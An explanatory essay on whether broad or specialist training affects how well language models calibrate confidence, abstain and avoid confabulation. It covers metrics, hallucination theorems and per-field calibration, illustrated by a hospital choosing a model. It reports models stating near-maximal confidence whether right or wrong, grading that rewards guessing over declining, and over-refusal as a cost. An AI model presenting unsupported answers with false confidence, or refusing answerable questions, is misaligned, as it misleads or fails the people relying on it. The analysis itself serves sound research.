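# Does training breadth trade off against calibration and honesty about uncertainty?

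## What do training breadth, calibration, abstention and confabulation mean?

Training breadth is the range of subjects and tasks in the data from which an AI model learns. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. That text may cover many fields, from cookery to contract law, or mostly one. A hospital that wants software to answer its doctors' questions can install a medical model or a general one. It will want the more accurate model, but it will also want to know which is more likely to flag a doubtful answer or give none, and which is more likely to make something up, when a question goes beyond what the model has learned.

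Either guess is plausible at first sight. A medical model was trained on more medicine, and may have clearer internal signals of gaps in its medical knowledge. A general model was trained on more kinds of question, including many that have no answer. To test such guesses, researchers measure calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy), abstention (declining to answer) and confabulation (presenting false or unsupported answers as fact). Researchers define each of these terms in more than one way, and the choice of definition can change which model looks better.

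### Breadth, and how a model becomes a specialist

Training breadth is distinct from a model's size, the quantity of its training data and the range of jobs people use it for, though all four tend to rise together. A footnote in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, quotes a legal definition of powerful general models from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The definition lists training on broad data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and usefulness across many contexts as separate conditions.

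Real models come in most of these combinations. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on clinical questions, including Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model with 70 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B, a general model with 3 billion. Comparing those two would reveal little about breadth because their sizes differ so much. A matched pair, meaning a specialist and the general model it was made from, gives better evidence when both take the same test. That evidence is still imperfect, because the specialist has usually had more training in total as well as narrower training.

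Developers have several routes to a specialist, and they often combine them.

- They can train a model from scratch on one field. This gives the purest specialist, but it leaves no general parent to compare it with.
- They can continue pretraining, which means taking a general model and carrying on with next-token prediction on text from the field, such as journal articles and clinical notes.
- They can use supervised fine-tuning, further training on example questions and answers. The examples carry a manner as well as content: a set in which every question gets a firm answer contains no instance of declining.
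- They can use reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, describe the usual order for current models: supervised fine-tuning, then training on human preferences, and more recently training on tasks such as mathematics where software can check the answer.
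- They can leave the general model alone and give it a search tool that covers approved sources in the field. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* points out, this does not alter the model's weights, and it makes refusal safer when the sources hold no evidence.

Adding a search tool specialises the system around the model but does not change the model's training breadth, so a good result for such a system is not evidence for narrow training.

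### Calibration and its measures

The usual formal definition of calibration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the correct one and P̂ for the model's confidence. Calibration is perfect when

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

In words: of the answers that carry confidence p, a share p is right. A hundred answers at 80% confidence should include 80 correct ones. No finite test can check this at every value of p, so researchers sort answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

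ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all the bins. Suppose a medical model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 75%, a gap of 0.15. In the second it is 60%, and there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

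ECE does not show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. It also averages over everything in the test, so it can be low even when the model has large calibration errors in individual fields, if those errors cancel out.

Many studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, and the score for the 100 answers above is 0.222. Scores of this kind do not measure calibration directly, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes, because they also reward a model for telling easy cases from hard ones.

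Suppose the same model had attached a confidence of 69% to every answer. Because it got 69 of the 100 right, its ECE would fall to zero, and its Brier score would improve slightly, to 0.214. But its confidence would no longer help a doctor choose which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a similar case, a constant confidence of 0.6, to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

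The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The constant 69% confidence scores 0.5, while the original confidences score 0.58 despite their worse ECE.

A model can also rank its answers perfectly but be badly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gives 99% confidence to each of 50 right answers and 95% to each of 50 wrong ones has an AUROC of 1. Its average confidence is 97% but its accuracy is 50%, so its ECE with ten equal-width bins is 0.47.

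Milder versions occur in practice. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial general model, for its confidence on trivia questions and found an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.41. Their test deliberately over-represented questions on which the model's answers varied, which lowers accuracy and probably makes the overconfidence look worse than in ordinary use. In Testoni and Calixto's clinical test, the small Llama-3.2-3B ranked its answers better than any other model they compared but was among the worst calibrated.

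If a model ranks its answers well but is too confident throughout, its developers can often fix this after training. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities, worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets. Developers fit this number on a set of questions held back for the purpose, and the method assumes that later questions will resemble them. A hospital whose patients differ from the held-back cases cannot rely on that assumption. Rescaling also cannot help when a model gives right and wrong answers the same score.

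### Three ways of reading a model's confidence

All of these formulas need a confidence value. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the common ways to get one into token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and confidence that the model states in words or numbers.

To use token probabilities, a researcher starts with the probability the model computes for every possible next token at each step. The researcher can then combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, for instance by taking their geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long. For stated confidence, the researcher asks the model to give its confidence as a number. For agreement, the researcher asks the same question several times with some randomness in the output. If the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 attempts, the score is 0.6.

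Agreement is harder to count in free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers that imply each other and then compute how widely the attempts spread over the groups.

These readings can disagree about the same model because they respond to different things. Token probability drops when an answer can be phrased in many ways, even if the model knows the fact. Agreement measures consistency, so it is high when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time. Stated confidence is generated text, so it is subject to habits learned in training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more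 than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. On the same questions, simple classifiers using the models' internal activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8.

The measure of confidence that looks best varies from test to test. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that token probability was better calibrated than stated confidence on multiple-choice questions in African languages (ECE of 0.429 versus 0.561), but the two were about equal in English. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and found that agreement tracked correctness most closely, while stated confidence was the better guide to which answers to drop. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely, and 50 questions are too few to establish which measure is better.

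Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ran a more careful comparison across 20 settings, pairing each of five open models with each of four question sets. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, then measured the answer's token probability after the bare question and after the full prompt that had originally produced it.

| Average over 20 settings | Token probability, bare question | Token probability, original prompt | Stated confidence |
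|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |

Stated confidence has the higher AUROC in one context and the lower AUROC in the other, even though the answers are the same. Average ECE looks steady only because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The better-calibrated signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. By contrast, changing how ECE is estimated moved the comparison by less than 0.03.

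A finding that a medical model is better calibrated than the general model it was trained from should therefore specify which kind of confidence the researchers measured and what text came before the measurement. Both models need to be measured in the same way. Stated confidence matters especially to the hospital because it is usually the only one of the three kinds that a doctor sees.

### Abstention and confabulation

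Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention as a response that refrains from directly answering the question. "I don't know" qualifies, and so does a reply that points out what is missing. One of their examples asks how much prednisone to give a dog on a prescription of 5 mg per kg, without giving the dog's weight. They sort the occasions for abstaining into six overlapping kinds:

- nobody knows the answer
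- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal viewpoint
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

They exclude refusals made for safety or policy reasons, where the model may well have the answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts such refusals as abstention. Including them can mislead anyone comparing models on uncertainty, because a model that declines many risky medical requests to avoid harm may appear to be declining because it is unsure of the answers.

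The survey lays out the possible outcomes in a grid. Here it is with invented numbers for 100 questions, 80 of which have an answer:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable (80) | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Unanswerable (20) | none possible | 12 | 8 |

Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Kirichenko and colleagues use this definition, as does *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026). The formula in Wen and colleagues' survey also includes wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator, so every error counts as a failure to abstain. By that formula, the same model scores 8 of 40, or 20%. Over-refusal is the share of answerable questions that the model declines, here 10 of 80, or 12.5%.

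Confabulation has a broad sense and a narrow one. NIST uses the word for erroneous or false content that a system presents confidently, including output that contradicts the prompt or the system's own earlier statements. Its example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Most papers call this hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one attempt and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on the next. Their method catches these errors but misses an error that the model repeats every time. The broad sense is more useful for comparing a specialist with a general model, since a false answer misleads a doctor whether or not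 it is arbitrary.

The rate also depends on the denominator. The model's 32 false answers in the example are 32% of all questions but 39% of the 82 it answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts only answers to questions that the model should have declined, 12 of the 32 in this example.

None of these rates means much alone. A model that declines every question has a confabulation rate of zero and perfect abstention recall, but it is useless because its over-refusal rate is 100%. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, gives a less extreme example. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the facts for 38.8% of the questions, but their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. Llama looks clearly preferable, since it gave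 as many good answers and confabulated much less. Other models declined about half of the questions, which the paper treats as a limit on their usefulness.

How much a model must withhold to become reliable depends on its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical of published results on factual questions. The model had to discard 52% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from about 0.95. The exact percentages are specific to the simulation, but it shows that a well-calibrated model can still have to withhold many correct answers to reduce its errors.

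Test design can also affect how often models abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that offering "Unknown" as an option can itself make models decline more often, in tests that included medical examination questions. A specialist model trained throughout with such an option and a general model trained without it might abstain at different rates for this reason alone.

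### Why a faithful report can still be wrong

Some researchers use "honesty" to mean something very close to calibration. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* defines a model as honest if its confidence matches its actual ability, as measured by the correctness of its answers. Yona and colleagues usefully distinguish calibration, which compares a model's confidence with whether its answers are correct, from honesty about uncertainty, which compares what the model expresses with its own internal signals. Honesty in this sense does not imply that the model has intentions.

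Suppose a medical model learned a dosage from a guideline that has since changed. It gives the old dose in ten out of ten attempts, with high token probabilities, and states 95% confidence. That statement faithfully reports its internal state, but the dose is wrong. A model with many such outdated facts will be honest but badly calibrated. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and think that only better knowledge can remove them. The reverse happens when a model's internal confidence varies between 40% and 95% across questions but it states 70% every time. If 70% of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated, even though its statements hide that variation.

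*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives a formula for the faithfulness of a response with L sentences:

F = 1 − (1/L) × Σ |dec(s) − conf(s)|.

Here dec(s) is how decisive sentence s sounds to a reader, and conf(s) is the model's internal confidence in it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula does not include the correct answer. If we measure internal confidence by agreement among attempts and count the model's 95% as a decisiveness of 0.95, the outdated dosage scores 1 − |0.95 − 1| = 0.95, close to perfect.

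Steyvers and colleagues separated the two properties in an experiment with GPT-4.1-mini. They trained one version to state its raw agreement score, which is training in faithfulness, and another to state the accuracy that had gone with that score in the past. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, for example, agreement in 8 of 10 attempts might correspond to only 35% accuracy. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.61 on those questions. Training on raw agreement reduced it to 0.31, and training on past accuracy reduced it to 0.05. The pattern was the same for grade-school mathematics and trivia, while AUROC hardly differed between the two versions. Faithful reporting therefore removed about half of the calibration error on the expert-level questions, and removing most of the rest required an outside answer key.

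Honesty is hard to measure because someone must choose which internal signal counts as the model's confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three estimators of internal confidence to the same reasoning traces and got different results for how faithfully the models expressed their confidence. DeepSeek-R1-8B was more faithful than the larger QwQ-32B on two of the estimators and slightly less faithful on the one based on repeated sampling.

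## Does theory say that broader models must report uncertainty worse?

Two lines of mathematical work that seem to favour specialists do not show that a model trained on many subjects must confabulate more than one trained on few. The main reason is that the theorems use "calibration" and "breadth" in special technical senses. One line of work proves that a language model fitted closely to its training text will make up a certain share of what it writes. The other proves that in many settings no model can produce every valid statement without also producing invalid ones.

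### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies facts with no learnable pattern, such as that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model can't work out such a fact from a rule, so it can know it only by having seen it. The paper's theorem doesn't cover inequalities such as 17 < 252,395, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

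The assumptions favor the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, the documents come independently from a fixed source, and the model writes without a prompt. The argument starts from an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. By this estimate, the chance that the next item from a source will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the statements in the training data report a fact found nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would report facts absent from the training data.

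A model whose output matches the source therefore spends about 20% of that output on statements it has not seen. Kalai and Vempala assume that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. Since false statements far outnumber true ones, nearly all of that 20% is false. In symbols, with probability at least 1 − ε,

rate of false statements ≥ M − C − 3R/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε) / n).

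Here M is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, C is the model's miscalibration, R is an upper limit on the ratio of true to false statements of this kind, and n is the number of training documents.

If 2 million of 10 million statements about who ate what report a meal mentioned only once, M is 0.2. If there are also a million possible false reports for every true one and ε is 0.01, the third term is 0.0003 and the last is about 0.002. A perfectly calibrated model then makes up at least 19.8% of the meals it reports. This lower bound drops to about 9.8% if the model's miscalibration is 0.1, and disappears at 0.2. The bound cannot be raised much in general, because a crude model that repeats known facts 80% of the time and invents statements the other 20% is almost perfectly calibrated and errs at most 20% of the time.

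In this theorem, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability each are, on average, equally frequent in the source. This differs from whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model could invent meals at the rate the theorem requires and attach an accurate confidence of 1% to each. The theorem therefore implies a conflict between truthful output and faithful imitation of text, but a model that confabulates can still report its doubt honestly.

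Simulations are consistent with the bound. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that false output rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, miscalibration rose and false output fell, in some cases by half.

However, miscalibration alone does not prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and prove that almost everything a model writes beyond its training data is then false, whether or not the model is calibrated. More data does not help as long as the model still goes beyond it, so in this setting a model is safe only if it never writes anything new.

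That conclusion depends on the assumption, which is less realistic for science. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic one, that some unseen statements form a frontier of plausible guesses, each with a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model guessing from this frontier would make, on average, one discovery for every falsehood. Much of medicine probably fits this assumption, since a new drug often resembles others in its class. A specialist model that never went beyond its training text would avoid the falsehoods but also miss the correct inferences.

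### From writing answers to judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to cases where a doctor asks a question and the model can reply that it does not know. The paper's central idea is that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

They set up a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training source and half are errors picked at random. They then turn the language model into a judge. It accepts a text if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

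error rate ≥ 2 × (share of items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the total that the source gives them. With prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones.

The proof covers the two ways the judge can fail, which are accepting errors and rejecting valid texts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model produces errors at least a tenth of the time. If the rejected texts make up a tenth of the source, they also make up a tenth of the model's output, give or take δ. Valid texts among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest of the rejected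 output must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of failure applies to only half of the test.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the judge gets 10% of the items wrong and δ is zero, the model errs on at least 19.5% of its responses. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by one constant would fit the training data better, and training should already have made that change.

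From this they recover the earlier result in a form with questions. With 99% probability over the random facts and training examples,

error rate ≥ S − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and S is the share of them whose question appears once with a real answer. If 20% of 100 million birthday examples are of this kind and δ is zero, the floor is 18%. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90 and the floor vanishes. The theorem is therefore informative about pretraining on huge collections of text but has nothing to offer on a small fine-tuning set, which is how many specialists come about.

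### A system that never confabulates

Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never makes anything up, which shows that errors are not inevitable for every system. It combines a fixed table of questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to any question they can't answer. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, for example. As a model of language, it has a large δ because it almost never produces the kinds of text that people write.

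The table avoids errors because it has a rule for questions outside it, not because it is small. A table with 100 million correct entries from every field would be just as safe. A medical language model has no such rule unless its developers add one. Asked about contract law, it still computes a probability for every next token and can write a fluent answer. The hospital's nearest equivalent to the table is a search system that declines to answer when its approved sources hold no evidence, and the model inside that system can be a general one.

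The price is heavy over-refusal, because the table cannot answer the many unforeseen questions that a language model could get right by generalising.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers could train any model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know".

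Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, a correct answer earns 1, and declining earns 0. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline. If it is 95% sure, its expected score is 0.5, so it should answer.

The arithmetic is correct. The paper also claims that confabulation persists because developers pursue high scores, but this is an argument about incentives, and no experiment in the paper isolates the effect. The incentive also does not depend on training breadth. Developers test general models on many benchmarks that reward guessing, and they may test a medical model on little besides multiple-choice exams graded the same way. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores builds the same incentive into training,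 though experiments are needed to measure how much it reduces abstention.

### Validity against full coverage

The other line of work doesn't use probabilities. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) treat generation as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, which can stand for all the valid statements in some domain. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list given to the algorithm, then reveals its strings one by one so that every string in it eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must output a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. The algorithm gets no feedback on whether its outputs belong to the chosen language. It succeeds if, from some point on, they all do.

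Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list, meaning any list, finite or infinite, whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that for most interesting lists no algorithm can work out which language the adversary picked.

At step t, the algorithm looks at the first t languages on the list and discards any that don't contain every string revealed so far. Of the remaining languages, it keeps each one that is a subset of every remaining language earlier on the list. The languages it keeps form a nested chain, and it outputs a string from the innermost. Eventually the true language joins the chain permanently. From then on, the innermost language is either the true language or a subset of it, so every output is valid. However, the innermost language may contain only a small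 part of the true one.

A simplified version of their example, with integers in place of strings, shows why the slice can stay small. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each starting point, the set of integers from there upwards. The adversary reveals 5, 7 and 6. The algorithm can safely answer 8, which belongs to every remaining candidate, and can then keep counting upwards forever without making an error.

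Suppose the algorithm must now cover the whole set. Its possible outputs must eventually include 4, 3, 2 and so on if the true set is all the integers, but those numbers are errors if the true set starts at 5. The adversary can reveal numbers from 5 upwards until the algorithm settles on "from 5", then reveal 4 and wait until it settles on "from 4", and continue downwards without end. The true set is then all the integers, and the algorithm has settled on the wrong set infinitely many times.

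Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this conflict is general. If no algorithm can identify the true language, then no algorithm in a large class can reach a point where its possible outputs are exactly the valid strings it has not yet seen. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time. The result still holds when the algorithm is allowed to miss a finite number of valid strings, provided its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

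Giving the algorithm examples of invalid strings removes the conflict for every countable list. In the case above, telling it that 4 is not in the set is enough. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as support for correcting models after pretraining. Developers can supply corrections to both specialist and general models.

The conflict also concerns complete coverage, which is a strict requirement. Validity is compatible with substantial coverage. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, cite a result by Kleinberg and Wei that for every countable list of languages, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors and still produce half of the true language. Half is the most that any algorithm can guarantee, because the adversary may reveal the other half first.

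Panigrahi and colleagues then let the algorithm keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For any error rate above zero and any coverage up to one half, they construct a collection of languages in which an algorithm can achieve both, but no algorithm can have a lower error rate, and none can cover more however often it errs. Accepting more errors therefore does not always increase coverage. These collections are uncountable, meaning that even an endless list could not include all their languages. Any collection that computer programs can describe is countable, so the result matters more for the theory than for choosing between two medical assistants.

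### Breadth of output is not breadth of training

In these proofs, a generator has breadth if it can output every valid string, regardless of how varied the subjects in its training data are. A model trained on every subject still has narrow output if it declines most questions. The conflict depends on whether the examples can ever rule out the wrong candidates, so a wider subject does not automatically produce it. Full coverage is impossible even in the integers example, which is about as narrow as a subject can be.

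The share of facts seen once is also distinct from variety. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter open model on sets of 10,000 materials drawn from 5,000 chemical systems (combinations of elements). They kept variety fixed and raised the share of examples whose system appeared only once from 0 to 40%. The model's correct predictions of new materials increased with that share, so variety could not explain the increase. In a separate test on unseen materials from the same database as the training data, a higher share increased both correct and false predictions.

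Adding data can move the share either way. Imagine a collection of 1,000 medical statements in which 200 report a fact found nowhere else, and add another 1,000 statements:

| Added statements | Medical facts seen once | Share of medical statements | Share of all statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| A second textbook repeating the same facts | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Case reports, each with a new fact | 1,200 | 60% | 60% |
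| Cookery, including 100 facts seen once | 200 | 20% | 15% |

The second and third rows of the table both describe further medical training, with opposite effects. Only the cookery row broadens the training. Kalai and Vempala show that their bound holds for each type of fact separately, so the floor on falsehoods among the model's medical statements stays at about 20% when cookery is added. The floor on medical falsehoods as a share of everything the model writes halves, but only because medicine is now half of what it writes.

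Broad training could lead to more errors because a model's memory is limited. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate errors on facts that a model never saw from errors on facts that it saw but could not store exactly. Storing one of 365 equally likely birthdays takes about 8.5 bits. A model that has less memory than that per fact and cannot decline to answer will get some birthdays wrong even though it saw them all.

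*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) adds that, for facts that follow no pattern, the most efficient use of scarce memory is to give some false statements high confidence. Instructing the model to decline when unsure would not catch those errors, because its confidence in them is high. Of two models of the same size, the one trained on more subjects may have to store more facts and so run into this problem sooner.

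Overload depends on how many facts a model must store relative to its capacity, not on how many subjects those facts cover. A medical model trained on a vast register of rare variants could be more overloaded than a general model trained on the main points of many fields. A specialist made by fine-tuning a general model also has to fit its new facts into parameters that already store what the general model learned.

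The hospital therefore can't use the theorems to decide which candidate would report uncertainty better. The minimum rate of medical falsehoods applies only while a model imitates its training text, and either kind of model can go below it by learning to decline questions. Narrow training does not teach a model to decline, and a model trained only on medicine will face prompts unlike its training data whenever a question falls outside medicine. Kalai and colleagues list such prompts among the causes of error, but the theory gives no rate for the resulting errors. To compare two real models, the hospital would need to know how often the relevant medical facts recur in each model's training data, how much each model has to store for its size, and whether its training included examples of declining.

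## Does broad training help calibration in every field?

General models often have good average calibration, but they may still be poorly calibrated in medicine, law or any other single field. The best-known experiments changed model size or the amount of training data, sometimes along with the range of subjects, and mostly scored calibration over a whole test. A newer test, AA-Omniscience, reports results by field. It measures how often models withhold answers they don't know, which is related to calibration but distinct from it.

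### The case for broad pretraining

In 2018, He and colleagues showed that a network trained from scratch is often about as accurate as a pretrained one. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) found in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that even when pretraining doesn't improve accuracy, it may greatly improve calibration and the detection of inputs unlike the training data. Their models were image classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. A pretrained classifier has seen more images as well as more kinds of image, so the gain cannot be attributed to variety alone.

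For language models, the usual reference is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made calibration worse. The models differed in size but were trained on the same range of subjects, so the improvement is evidence that size helps calibration but doesn't show whether breadth does.

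OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans 57 subjects. OpenAI read the model's confidence from its token probabilities. The pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007, which is close to perfect. The ECE rose to 0.074 after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into the kind of chatbot a hospital would install. Post-training hardly changed the model's breadth, because most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, but it increased the calibration error tenfold.

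### Why breadth is hard to isolate

None of these three studies varied the mix of subjects while holding model size and the quantity of data fixed. Such an experiment is hard to design. Suppose one model trains on 100 billion tokens of medical text, and another of the same size trains on 10 billion tokens in each of ten fields, including medicine. The second model trains on the same total but only a tenth as much medical text. If its confidence on medical questions is less reliable, the cause could be the nine extra subjects or the missing medical text. Giving it all 100 billion medical tokens removes that difference but raises its total to 190 billion, so the two models no longer train on the same quantity of data.

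A set of three models would come closer. The first would train on 10 billion medical tokens, the second on those plus 90 billion more medical tokens, and the third on the original 10 billion plus 90 billion from other fields. Comparing the second and third models' calibration on medical questions would show how the effect of adding other subjects compares with the effect of adding more medicine.

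Even then, a difference in accuracy could look like a difference in calibration. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.35 if 60% of its answers are right, and 0.10 if 85% are. The second figure is much better, but only the model's accuracy has changed, not how it reports confidence. A fair comparison would therefore also need questions on which the models are about equally accurate, or a measure such as AUROC that depends less directly on overall accuracy.

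### How a good average can hide bad calibration

Suppose a hospital tests a general model on 100 questions about medicines and 100 about employment law. The model states 80% confidence in every answer, but it gets 95 of the medicine questions right and 65 of the legal ones.

| | Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 100 | 80% | 95% | 15 points too low |
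| Employment law | 100 | 80% | 65% | 15 points too high |
| Both together | 200 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The pooled ECE is zero, although the model is off by 15 points in each field. In medicine, doctors who rely on the 80% figure will take time to check answers that are nearly always right. In law, the personnel office will expect 20 wrong answers out of 100 and get 35. GPT-4's pretraining ECE of 0.007 was also an average over many subjects, so it doesn't show how large the errors were within each subject.

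No adjustment based only on the stated confidence can fix this. Temperature scaling, for example, would give every 80% answer the same new value, and 80% is already the best single value for the two fields together. The model's developers or the hospital would have to recalibrate each field separately by collecting questions with known answers, measuring the model's accuracy at each level of stated confidence, and reporting that accuracy instead. The model would then report 95% on medicines and 65% on employment law.

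The correction also helps the model rank its answers. Before the correction, every answer had the same confidence, so the AUROC over all 200 questions was 0.5. Afterwards it is 0.73, because answers about medicines, which are more often right, now have higher confidence than answers about the law. Within each field the AUROC stays at 0.5, so the confidence scores still don't help a doctor find the five wrong answers about medicines.

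Recalibrating by field takes a lot of data. With 100 test questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 4 points by chance. With 10 questions it will be off by about 13, nearly as much as the error the hospital wants to correct. The method also can't correct for a field where nobody has collected questions, and someone has to decide which field each question belongs to, which is hard when a question about a nurse's liability for a dosing error belongs to both medicine and law.

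*Multicalibration*, a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, deals with overlapping groups of this kind. Its authors were concerned with fairness, since a risk score can be right on average over a population and wrong for particular groups of people. Their idea applies equally to groups of questions. Roughly, given a list of groups, a model is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if

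|P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p, question in S) − p| ≤ α, for every group S on the list and every confidence p.

This is Guo and colleagues' definition of calibration with the added condition that the equation must hold approximately within each group. The full definition allows exceptions for a small share of each group.

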